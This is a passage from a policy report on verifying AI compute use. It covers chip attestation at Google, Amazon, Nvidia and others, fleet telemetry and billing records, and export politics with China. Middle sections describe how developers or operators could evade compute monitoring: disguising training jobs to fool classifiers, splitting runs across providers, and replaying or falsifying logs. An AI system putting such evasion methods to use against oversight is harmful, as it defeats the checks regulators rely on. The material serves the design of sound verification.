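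Part of the protection comes from AMD, a merchant vendor. The 8tx pairs Google's accelerators with AMD processors, as TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* explains. AMD's security technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before allowing it direct access to protected memory. This puts the TPU inside the boundary, but important security details were still unpublished in mid-November 2026. It is unclear whether customers can check a TPU's signature themselves or have to rely on the AMD processor's check. According to Google's documentation at that time, customers could not attach TPUs to its standard confidential virtual machines, so those renting ordinary TPUs did not have this protection.

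### Amazon's Nitro system

Amazon's equivalent is Nitro, launched in 2017, which combines a set of cards, a security chip and a thin hypervisor (the software that divides a server into virtual machines). According to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026), the design prevents any AWS employee from logging in to a Nitro server or reading a customer's memory. In 2026 AWS added a new isolation component, backed by 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that information cannot leak between virtual machines. According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, Annapurna Labs designs both the Nitro hardware and Trainium, so Amazon has expertise in security hardware and AI chips in one organisation.

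AWS (2025) opened attestation in September 2025 to customers of EC2, its service for renting virtual machines, including machines with AI chips. Customers build their own software package and receive its reference hash. When a rented machine starts from that package, a component called NitroTPM measures the package and the Nitro hypervisor signs the measurement. Customers can set AWS's key service to release a decryption key only if the measurement matches the reference hash.

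An AWS product manager said in a talk, transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, that AWS places the accelerator within the protected boundary of the rented machine and that Trainium2 machines supported the attestation service. AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed two types of Trainium2 machine in April 2026, but none with Trainium3. The list also included many machines with Nvidia chips, so this form of attestation gave Amazon's own accelerators no advantage.

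An accelerator can be inside the boundary without having been measured. AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* lists registers for the boot manager, the security policy and the operating system, among other things, but none specifically for Trainium's firmware. A customer therefore learns which software the rented machine loaded, but has to trust AWS that the chip is a genuine Trainium with unaltered firmware.

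The first two registers matter more for an agreement between states. They would normally record the earliest boot code, which AWS controls, but AWS keeps their values constant so that it can update the code without breaking customers' checks. A report therefore looks the same before and after AWS changes that code. AWS can also update critical firmware on the Nitro cards while they are running. These practices suit a customer who trusts AWS to maintain the server, but they would leave a foreign verifier unable to see changes made by the company it was supposed to check.

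Amazon's attestation reports are easier for outsiders to check than the ones inside Private AI Compute. AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document* describes the report format and the steps for checking it, and AWS publishes the root certificate, which is valid for 30 years. Any organisation with a report can trace its signature back to that certificate. But the certificate is Amazon's own, so a valid signature can't rule out that Amazon signed a false report.

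NitroTPM does not work on Outposts, the AWS equipment that customers keep on their own premises. Amazon plans to sell Trainium systems, and a buyer who ran them without the Nitro hypervisor would not get attestation reports either. Amazon would need another way to sign reports for those systems.

### Microsoft, Meta and the Caliptra design

Microsoft introduced Cerberus, a root of trust for server hardware, in 2017. It also rents out confidential virtual machines, which use protections in AMD and Intel processors. It is unclear whether its Maia AI chips can sign reports about their own firmware, or whether attestation covers only the servers that contain them.

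Meta has no cloud customers, but it processes private messages. Private Processing, which it announced in 2025 for AI features in WhatsApp, uses confidential virtual machines and GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of accelerator Nvidia sells) with a confidential mode. This shows that Meta knows how to use attestation, but not that it has built attestation into its own chip, MTIA. It is also unclear whether MTIA is inside any attested boundary.

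Caliptra could extend attestation to accelerators from all these companies. It is an open design for a root of trust, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia introduced in 2022. A chip company builds it into a processor or accelerator, and the chip can then measure its own firmware and sign a report. Because the design is public, a foreign verifier could study it for flaws.

Reading the design would not prove that a particular chip contained it. Baker and colleagues list "hardware design attestation" among the unsolved problems. It means scanning a chip's physical layout and checking that it matches the code that describes the design. They also call for well-tested open designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing, and for leading AI chips to adopt them. Caliptra could meet part of that need, but two of the four companies that introduced it sell their chips to other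 companies, so it gives in-house designers no obvious lead.

### Nvidia's attestation

Nvidia built confidential computing into the H100 GPU, as its white paper on the technology describes. Each GPU has its own private key, with a certificate from Nvidia, and can sign a report about its firmware. Nvidia provides reference values, so a customer can check the report without relying on whoever runs the server.

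Cloud companies now rent out this protection. One Google Cloud customer said it chose an Nvidia-based machine because it needed signed evidence that both the processor and the GPU were running in a trusted execution environment. Google offered this on Nvidia hardware before it offered the 8tx. Nvidia has also extended the protection from single chips to whole racks. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 processors, according to VentureBeat, which matters for large models because their data constantly moves between chips.

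The most demanding published system in Google's cloud also uses Nvidia chips. Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests that are too complex for a phone, and until 2026 it ran only in Apple's own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how the company moved some of this work to Google Cloud that June, using Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors and Google's Titan chip. Apple chose Nvidia hardware even though it had based its new models on Gemini technology, which Google runs on TPUs. The choice shows that Nvidia's attestation was good enough for a customer that did not want to rely on Google's assurances. It doesn't prove that TPUs fell short on security, because Apple may have chosen Nvidia for reasons of supply, software or timing.

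| Hardware | Is the accelerator inside the attested boundary? | Who can check? |
|---|---|---|
| TPUs in Private AI Compute | Yes, in a server with keys bound to Titan | Mainly Google |
| TPU 8tx | Yes, an AMD processor checks each TPU | Customers, but the details are unpublished |
| Trainium2 in EC2 | Yes, but the report lists no measurement of its firmware | Anyone who receives the report and trusts Amazon's certificate |
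| Maia | Unclear | Unclear |
| MTIA | Unclear | Unclear |
| Nvidia data-centre GPUs since the H100 | Yes, the GPU signs its own report | Anyone who receives the report and trusts Nvidia's certificate |

The premise that in-house designers have a head start is therefore weak, at least for the accelerator itself. A likely explanation is that they keep custody of their chips. Google can protect a TPU in its own building with guards, internal keys and control of the software. Nvidia's chips go into buildings that other companies run, so the people who use them have a greater need for evidence that does not come from the operator.

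Google's chip sales now create the same need for TPUs. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, said some customers would be able to install the 8tx in their own data centres. He argued that the technology makes it harder for a facility's operators to reach sensitive data. The French technology publication LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) judged Google's two newest systems more suitable for private data centres than for the cloud. Selling chips may reduce the return on a verification feature, but it also gives the designer a reason to build attestation that outsiders can check.

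Cloud companies that design their own chips still have an advantage, because they can switch a function on across their own fleets. Google can require every server to attest before joining a service, whereas operators decide whether to use Nvidia's confidential mode.

### Why the companies built it

The companies built these systems mainly to keep secrets. Presenters in the AWS talk said customers want to protect data from AWS's staff and sometimes from their own employees. Developers also want to protect model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, because anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Attestation also lets organisations that don't trust each other work together. For example, two hospitals could combine patient records on a machine that neither can look inside, after checking that it runs only the agreed analysis.

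Privacy is also a selling point. Haranas reported that in December 2026 AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, gave Nitro's security as one reason customers run Nvidia chips on AWS. Google's *Private AI Compute* presents the service of that name as a way for people to use powerful models without giving up personal privacy. Google has kept extending the service, and Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced stored memory that works across a user's devices.

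Attestation also protects the cloud companies themselves. An attacker who altered a cloud server's firmware might be able to spy on every customer who rented it afterwards. The Nitro security chip lets AWS measure and validate the system with a hardware root of trust, and Google's Titan chip does the same. A company would want this protection even if it didn't sell confidential computing.

All this lowers the cost of a verification feature, since a designer that already has keys, certificates, measured boot and a secure update system doesn't need to pay for them again. But the existing business doesn't provide the outside gain that the earlier example depended on, because customers who pay for privacy are not asking to let a foreign government check how the chips are used.

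Verification is technically compatible with secrecy. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes hardware that could report how much computing a training run used, or which data, without revealing the model. The paper also suggests a commercial motive for chip designers. If governments could see how exported chips were used, they might have less reason to restrict exports, and the designers could sell to more customers. That would help Nvidia at least as much as Google.

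Existing systems sometimes make verification harder, though. Private AI Compute discards a user's data at the end of a session, blocks data from leaving the protected area by default, and gives Google only anonymous statistics. These are sensible privacy protections, but they leave few records for an inspector who wants to know what the chips did. Engineers could add a log of which programs ran and how many operations they used, without recording any contents. Users would then have to trust that the log recorded nothing else.

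### What a foreign verifier would still need

Apple's arrangement with Google is the closest existing model for a verifier that does not trust the operator. Apple keeps a ledger of all the Google Cloud hardware in its system. It can add entries, but nobody can remove one unnoticed. It requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak data if compromised. Apple also promises to publish all the software for inspection and give researchers access to working machines. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla add that the two companies developed open-source software for the host servers. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer of 2026.

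State B would want all of this but would be in a weaker position than Apple. Apple decides which software its system may run, whereas State A would decide what runs in its own data centres. Apple's vendors are independent of each other, but Intel, Nvidia and Google are all American, so if A were the United States, B might worry that the government could put pressure on all three.

A failed check would also have different consequences. If a server fails Apple's check, the phone doesn't send its data and Google has nothing to steal, but a training run in A's data centre can continue even if a server there fails B's check or never responds. B would have evidence of a problem only if it already knew the server existed. To find machines missing from the reports, B would need inspections or a register of chips.

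Under a treaty, the keys would also need stronger physical protection than in the cloud, where a customer rarely needs to assume that its provider will take the chips apart. Google counts the guards and barriers at its data centres among the defences of Private AI Compute. In a treaty, the people who control the building are on the prover's side, so B could not rely on them to stop someone from opening a server and extracting a key. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that the hardware might have to resist well-resourced attackers, potentially including states.

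B would also need to know what the hashes stand for. A hash of secret firmware shows that A is running the same program as last month, but not what the program does. B would have to review the source code and compile it, alone or with experts it trusted, to confirm that the result had the same hash. Google could keep its reference values internal for Private AI Compute because it was checking its own machines. A foreign verifier would need to approve the values before it could rely on them.

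That work would never be finished, because firmware keeps changing. In October 2025 an update to AMD-based machines at Google Cloud changed the format of their attestation reports, which could stop customers' checking software from working until they updated it. In February 2026 Google reported a vulnerability in the firmware behind Intel's confidential computing. If A's fleet contained four types of machine and each received an update every two months, B would have to review 24 updates a year. A's machines might remain vulnerable while A waited for B's approval, but if A didn't wait, B would receive reports about software it hadn't yet checked.

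Even with trusted keys and firmware, B would still need evidence about the workload. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate research problem. Given trusted system software, the verifier must identify the program that ran and the model and data it used, even if the operator tried to disguise them. O'Gara and colleagues discuss possible components, including secure meters and counters that can only go up. A signed counter could stop an operator from under-reporting the total work, and a workload record could connect that work to a particular program.

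Amazon's report format already has room for a link to such a record. Besides the boot measurements, it allows up to 1,024 bytes of additional data, which the Nitro hypervisor signs with the rest. A logging program could list every job a machine ran in a month, hash the list and put the hash in that field. The hash would be 48 bytes long, whatever the length of the list, if the program used the same hash function as Amazon's measurements. B could later check that nobody had changed the list since Nitro signed the hash. To trust that the list was complete, B would also need to have verified that the program recorded every job and that neither A nor Amazon could run work in a layer beneath the program.

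## What fleet monitoring and billing records reveal about AI workloads

Cloud companies already keep detailed records of what their chips do so that they can bill customers, schedule jobs and find broken machines. Attestation shows which software a machine loaded but little about its later work. Ordinary business records may therefore give a government more information than attestation does about how much computing an AI developer has used.

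### What operators record

Cloud companies usually charge for accelerators by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what else these companies record, using privacy policies, other public information and interviews with six commercial providers. The table summarises the findings.

| Record | Examples | What it can show | Can a customer falsify it? |
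|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who is renting | Often |
| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between servers | Roughly how much work the chips did, and what kind | Partly, by changing how the work runs, which probably slows it down |
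| Server measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | The same, more precisely | Partly, at a similar cost |
| Code and data | The program, the training data | What the work was for | Providers normally cannot inspect it |

Operators know more about their own work. Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency*, describe how Google measures the TPUs that run its internal jobs. Google multiplies three fractions:

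- Scheduling goodput is the share of the fleet's total chip-time in which jobs have all the chips they need at once.
- Runtime goodput is the share of that time in which jobs make progress that they go on to save.
- Program goodput is the time a job would take at the chips' top speed, divided by the time it really takes.

If these three measures were 95%, 90% and 50%, the fleet would be doing about 43% of its theoretical maximum useful work. To calculate program goodput, Google estimates from a model's structure how many operations the program needs. It can also break down its figures by training, live service to users and bulk inference. Google therefore already has most of the information an AI agreement would require about its own work, namely the number of operations and their purpose. It would have to add back work lost in crashes, because runtime goodput excludes this work and a limit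 on training would probably count it.

Meta has no cloud customers to bill, but it must find faulty chips. According to Meta (2025), hardware failures caused over 66% of the interruptions when it trained its Llama 3 models. The hardest faults to find are silent data corruptions, in which a chip gets a calculation wrong without reporting an error. Meta puts the rate at about one fault per thousand devices, so a cluster of 50,000 chips might have about 50 such faults. Because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results, one bad value can spread through the whole cluster.

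Meta looks for these faults with three tools. Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs very short tests alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days. Hardware Sentinel looks for suspicious patterns in the errors that programs produce, without running any tests. Meta wants to apply what it has learned to the design of its own MTIA chips.

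Most fleet monitoring data shows whether a chip is healthy, not what it is working on. But Meta describes a way to check chips by repeating randomly chosen training steps on other machines and comparing the results. An inspector could do the same, starting from a saved copy of the model, to check that a declared training run took place. The inspector would need a machine that both sides trusted with the model and its data.

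### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues argue that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries between regulators and AI developers, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what customers tell them, and cut off customers who break the rules. The proposal covers companies that rent out computing and those, such as Meta, that supply it only to themselves.

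Cloud companies could check the identity of anyone who wants enough chips to train a frontier model, just as banks must find out who their customers are and who ultimately owns them. A customer can give a false name or disguise its internet address, so these checks should be thorough. Providers could investigate each customer closely because few want that many chips.

When Heim and colleagues published their proposal in March 2024, US policy was moving in this direction. Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. It also required companies to report very large computing clusters, and cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained models above that threshold. The Department of Commerce then proposed rules for checking foreign customers' identities.

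President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act still places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and that none had set up an independent technical way to check them. Providers have kept the records that Heim and colleagues wanted to use, but these governments have not built a system to use them.

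### Estimating how much computing a customer used

The basic estimate is:

Operations = number of chips × top speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that a job achieves in practice. Suppose a customer rents 50,000 chips for 60 days, each with a top speed of 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. That is typical of recent hardware. Zhang, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, give 2.25 × 10¹⁵ for Nvidia's B200 and 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for AMD's MI355X, both in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, the total is:

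50,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations

The bill shows the number and type of chips and the rental period, but not the utilisation. That leaves a wide range:

| Utilisation | Total operations |
|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 40% | 2.6 × 10²⁶ |
| 60% | 3.9 × 10²⁶ |

If the limit is 10²⁶ operations, this uncertainty doesn't matter, because all three totals are above it. The customer would stay under the limit only if utilisation fell below about 15%, so the bill alone justifies asking what the customer was doing.

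Utilisation matters more for smaller clusters. Over 60 days, a cluster of fewer than about 12,900 of these chips could not reach the limit even at 60% utilisation, while one with more than about 38,600 would pass it even at 20%. For clusters between those sizes, a verifier would need measurements from the servers.

The top speed is also uncertain. Many accelerators run 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a customer who trained in 8-bit could perform about twice as many operations for the same bill. Lowering a chip's power limit can also slow it down. Zhang and colleagues report that Meta limits its B200s to 750 watts so that it can cool them with air, whereas the standard version runs at 1,000 watts.

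Electricity use provides a rough check that is independent of the cloud company's own records. At 1,000 watts each, 50,000 busy chips draw 50 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If a company declared 10,000 busy chips but the electricity meter showed 50 megawatts, the company would need to explain the difference. But 50,000 chips limited to 750 watts draw the same power as 37,500 chips running at 1,000 watts, so a meter reading cannot show which of two similar chip counts is correct.

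A fixed limit will also affect more customers as chips improve. Heim and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a customer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation to reach 10²⁶ operations. About 15,000 chips as fast as those in the example would be enough.

These figures are upper bounds for any single job, because the bill would be the same if the customer had trained 50 small models or run models only to answer users' questions.

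### Telling training from other work

Hardware measurements can help a cloud provider tell frontier training runs from live services. According to Heim and colleagues, a frontier training run probably keeps tens of thousands of chips steadily busy. The chips exchange data in regular patterns and send little to the internet. Activity in live services rises and falls with user demand. A provider could write rules based on these signs or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort jobs by type.

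Heim and colleagues cite research in which the best classifiers identified the type of model a deep-learning job used with at least 95% accuracy. The data came from *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, for which Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) ran 3,430 jobs on a research cluster with 448 Nvidia chips and labelled each job with its model type. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then trained the classifiers on seven measurements from each chip, including its temperature, memory use and power draw.

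Ansari describes this as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training. But Tang and colleagues describe all the labelled jobs as AI training, so the classifiers never had to distinguish training from other workloads. The researchers also ran the jobs themselves, so nobody was trying to fool the classifiers. Heim and colleagues warned that real customers' jobs would vary more, and that even a 5% error rate might be too high if mistakes led to reports to a regulator.

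Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary measurements from Nvidia chips could distinguish AI training from other workloads. They recorded 1,404 runs, including inference, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, and their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. They also disguised some training jobs as other work. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest types of disguised job, which the classifier had not seen before.

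Even at the better figure, the classifier would raise many false alarms if training were rare. In the main test, it caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3% of other runs. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are training. It would probably catch all 20 but also flag about 30 of the other 980, so about three in five flags would be wrong. Asking 50 customers to explain their jobs is manageable, but reporting all 50 to a regulator would be unfair to most of them. Heim and colleagues suggest that customers first declare what they plan to do. The provider would then compare its measurements with the declaration and investigate unclear cases.

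These experiments used at most eight chips at a time, so nobody yet knows how well a classifier would work against a determined customer with tens of thousands. They also used only Nvidia chips. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would have to repeat the work on their own accelerators, which may produce different patterns.

A customer who rents chips controls its own programs but not the measurements, which the cloud company takes. If the cloud company wants to mislead a verifier, it can report measurements it never took or replay old ones from permitted work, and a better classifier would not reveal this. The two-state case carries this risk because the operator is on State A's side.

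The verifier could take its own measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five seconds of readings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. The operator's software can't control the probe, but someone has to install it and make sure nobody tampers with it, which would probably mean keeping inspectors on site.

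### Customers who use several providers

Each cloud company sees only the work on its own machines. Anthropic uses both Google's and Amazon's chips, so neither company's records show Anthropic's total computing use. Anthropic has ordinary commercial reasons for splitting its work, but a developer that wanted to stay under a reporting threshold could do the same.

Heim and colleagues expect that splitting a training run across providers to avoid reporting will be difficult for the largest models. If a new model needs 10²⁷ operations and each provider reports customers who reach 10²⁶, the developer would need more than ten providers, and few companies have enough chips to be one of them. Chips in different data centres also exchange data more slowly than chips in the same one. But this argument is weaker for runs closer to the limit. A developer could divide the 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the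 earlier example among three providers and stay below the limit at each.

Providers could respond by tracking how fast a customer uses computing, as well as the total. In the example, the customer performs 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. If it moved to another provider after three weeks, its total at the first provider would still be below 10²⁶, but that provider could already have seen from the speed that the customer could pass the limit within 23 or 24 days. Providers could also combine their figures, but they would have to do so without revealing customers' plans to competitors or breaking competition law, so a regulator might be better placed to add up the totals.

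### Why AI developers resist disclosure

Cloud contracts limit what providers may look at. According to Heim and colleagues, providers don't access customers' data without permission unless the law requires it or they need to keep the machines running. Measurements of power and traffic are less sensitive, and providers already collect many of them. But a provider that wanted to use them to check customers' claims would have to explain this in its terms of service.

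AI developers have reasons to object even to that. Google rents TPUs to Anthropic and also develops Gemini, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. A competitor could learn from records of chip use when a large training run began and how big it was. It could also learn from utilisation how efficiently the developer trains its models, which is valuable when a single run costs tens of millions of dollars or more.

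The 95% result is a reason for caution about sharing detailed telemetry. If seven simple measurements can identify the type of model a job uses, more detailed data could reveal part of the model's design. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that used physical measurements to recover the structure of AI models and even their weights. A developer might trust its cloud provider not to attempt this, but would have less reason to trust a foreign government.

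Providers would reduce the risk by sending only summaries instead of telemetry, such as whether a customer had passed 10²⁶ operations or the customer's total for each quarter. A reader can't work out utilisation from a total of 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations without also knowing how many chips the customer used and for how long. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers might report to the government only when they have good reason to suspect a violation. This could work if the government trusts the provider, but State B couldn't tell whether a lack of reports meant there were no violations.

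Signed records could make a summary easier to check. The provider would send the verifier a signed hash of each day's log, similar to the monthly hash that Amazon's report format could include. The verifier would later choose a few days at random, and the provider would have to show it those days' logs, perhaps in a secure room.

Suppose the provider falsified 30 of 60 daily logs and the verifier opened five at random. The verifier would see at least one false log about 97% of the time. But the signature would not show that the log was false, so the verifier would need to compare it with another source, such as an electricity meter or the verifier's own probe.

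### What Nvidia can see after a sale

Nvidia has none of these records for most of the chips it sells, because its customers run them. Since May 2026 it has offered those customers a free monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on their servers that sends measurements of the chips and the connections between them to Nvidia's cloud service, which alerts customers to faults, overheating and idle chips. According to Nvidia, the program cannot change anything on the servers, and anyone can read its source code. On the two newest generations of chips, the service also uses attestation to check daily that the firmware is genuine.

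The service can also show where chips are, which might help detect smuggling. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that customers don't have to use it, and smugglers presumably won't. Nvidia has been careful to present the software as optional, and said when announcing it in December 2025 that its chips contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

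Cloud companies therefore have a large advantage over Nvidia in fleet monitoring, whether or not they design their own chips. AWS can bill for an Nvidia chip in its data centre just as it does for a Trainium chip. The measurements that Rahman and Tajdari used are available on every recent Nvidia data-centre chip, and reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip down. Oracle, which designs no AI accelerators, can keep the same records as Google or Amazon. A rule that required cloud companies to report large customers could cover their Nvidia chips as soon as it took effect, which matters because Nvidia supplies most of the computing power at Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

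Designing its own chip helps a cloud company mainly with measurements that today's chips can't provide, such as an operation count that the chip itself signs. It helps less once the chip leaves the company's data centres. Google and Amazon would need their own version of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence to monitor the systems they sell. Their customers could refuse it, as Nvidia's can, unless the sales contract required it.

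## Exposure to China and foreign demands for local control

Nvidia has a commercial reason to keep its monitoring software optional. It spent years trying to sell AI chips in China, where the government suspects American chips of containing hidden controls. A verification feature could also hurt Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta in China. They don't depend on selling chips there, but all four do other business with Chinese companies. Google and Amazon also want to sell chips to buyers in other countries, some of whom are wary of the US government too.

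### How a verification feature can cost Chinese orders

A Chinese company that buys American chips with location verification risks revealing the location and size of its data centres to the US government. The US government might also be able to switch the chips off in a crisis. Location verification itself creates only the first risk, because a chip can respond to a timing message without having a shutdown function. But the buyer can't easily confirm that a chip has no shutdown function, because the firmware is usually secret and the designer could add the function in a later update.

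Nvidia ran into this problem in 2025 with the H20, a slower chip designed to stay within US export limits. Washington restricted H20 sales in April and said in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden ways into the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no technical evidence of any. Chinese officials still discouraged companies from buying the H20, and sales did not recover.

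At that point no US law required tracking, so a proposal in Congress had been enough to raise suspicion. In July 2026 senators planned to add the Chip Security Act, which deals with tracking, and two other export control bills to the annual defence bill. China has kept objecting. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy in Washington accused the US of "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology.

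### What Nvidia still has at stake in China

Nvidia's direct sales to China are now small. China, including Hong Kong, brought in about $17 billion, or 13% of Nvidia's revenue, in the financial year to January 2025. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the same quarter, so these sales made up about 2.2% of it.

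These sales were mainly of the H200, which is as fast as the H100 but has more memory. In January 2026 the US began considering applications to export the H200 to China case by case, and it approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each chip had to pass through the United States, where the government charged a 25% tariff, which made the sales worth less to Nvidia. For example, Nvidia's usual gross margin of about 75% would be $18,750 on a $25,000 chip, but only $12,500 if Nvidia paid the whole tariff.

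In November 2026 Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and that its forecasts included no such sales. Kress did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent. Beijing had already restricted imports, and Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, about six times Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter.

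A company with no current sales in China can still care about future ones. The expected cost of a verification feature in China is roughly:

Loss per chip = *c* × *p* × M

Here *c* is China's expected share of the designer's demand, *p* is the chance that the feature causes the designer to lose that share, and *M* is the margin, which was $20,000 in the earlier example. The table uses a guess of 25% for *p*.

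| Case | China's expected share | Loss per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2025 | 13% | $650 |
| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | 2% | $100 |
| Nvidia with sales halted, and a one-in-five chance of returning to 13% | 2.6% | $130 |
| A designer with no prospect of Chinese sales | 0% | $0 |

In the earlier example, the seller's total loss from reduced demand was $200 a chip. Even a modest hope of returning to China could account for more than half of that loss.

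But *p* may be much lower than 25%, because Beijing has its own reasons to refuse Nvidia's chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who says Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's better ones. If Beijing refuses the chips anyway, a verification feature costs Nvidia nothing there. With *p* at 5%, the cost in the table's third case would fall from $130 to $26 a chip.

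Nvidia's management may also be giving China less weight. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for months for the H200 licences, resigned as chief executive in November 2026. The board has since set up a committee on national security policy, export controls and trade risk. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", quoted in Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

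### Whether in-house chips are sold or rented in China

None of the four hyperscalers has announced sales or rentals of its own AI chips in mainland China. Google Cloud has no data-centre region there. AWS and Microsoft Azure have regions there but have not advertised their own chips, Trainium and Maia, in them. Meta does not rent out its MTIA chips, and China blocks Facebook and Instagram, the services that use them.

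US export rules make this unlikely to change soon. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, anywhere in the world, according to May 2026 guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). For example, Google would need a licence to sell TPUs to a Chinese company's data centre in Germany.

The January rule that opened the way for the H200 would probably not help in-house designers much. According to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a guide from a data-centre services company, the rule moved the H200 and AMD's MI325X to case-by-case review. Ironwood is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200, so it probably doesn't qualify for that review. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) also limits a product's shipments to China and Macau to half of its shipments to customers for use in the United States.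 An in-house designer keeps most of its chips, so it may have few such domestic shipments to count.

The in-house designers therefore lose almost nothing directly if China objects to a feature on their chips. They also have fewer potential future sales to lose than Nvidia, since they have never built a Chinese market for these chips.

### Other business with China

China requires a local licence to run a public cloud, so AWS and Azure work through Chinese partners that hold the licences. Sinnet operates the AWS region in Beijing, NWCD operates the one in Ningxia, and 21Vianet operates Azure's Chinese regions. Customers need separate accounts for these regions. The Chinese government could put pressure on them by delaying a licence or telling state-owned companies to use a Chinese cloud. Neither Amazon nor Microsoft publishes revenue for these regions. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told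 Congress in June 2024 that about 1.5% of the company's revenue came from China, which would be about $3.7 billion a year.

Meta earns far more from China, although hardly anyone there can use its main services, because Chinese exporters, online shops and game companies pay it to advertise to people in other countries. Meta's annual report for 2024 lists $18.35 billion in revenue from China, up from $7.4 billion two years earlier. That was about 11% of the company's total revenue, roughly five times the share that Nvidia earned from direct sales to China in autumn 2026.

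Amazon's filings give no figure for its exposure to China, but they state that sellers based there account for significant portions of its revenue from seller services and advertising. Those businesses brought in about $212 billion in 2024. If sellers in China provided an illustrative fifth of that, their share would be about $42 billion. Amazon also buys significant portions of its components and finished goods from suppliers in China.

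Chinese advertisers use Google to reach customers abroad, but Google does not publish its revenue from them. In February 2025, China's market regulator opened an antitrust investigation into Google just as new US tariffs took effect, and reportedly dropped it that September. A company can therefore be a target in a trade dispute even if most of its services are blocked in China.

These sums are much larger than the likely cost of any verification feature, but they have little connection to the chips. The Chinese regulator had a plausible security complaint about the H20 because a tracking function on it could affect a data centre in Shanghai. An operation counter on a Trainium chip in Indiana would affect nobody in China. Beijing could retaliate against Amazon's shopping business, but that would hurt Chinese exporters who have few other ways to reach American shoppers. It would be more likely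 to retaliate over a broad US trade measure than over one company's design choice.

If a feature on MTIA chips had a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing Meta a tenth of its Chinese advertising revenue for a year, the expected loss would be about $1.8 million in revenue. If Meta had 500,000 of the chips, that would be under $4 a chip. At a probability of 1 in 20, the expected loss would be about $184 a chip, but there is no obvious reason for the probability to be that high for a chip that never enters China.

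An international agreement could also reverse China's position. If China signed one that required reporting large training runs, it would want evidence from Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and would have more reason to object if the companies refused to provide it. In 2025 China objected to functions that Washington might control. It would find it easier to accept a feature that Chinese experts could inspect, under rules that also applied to Huawei's chips.

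### Chinese customers of data centres abroad

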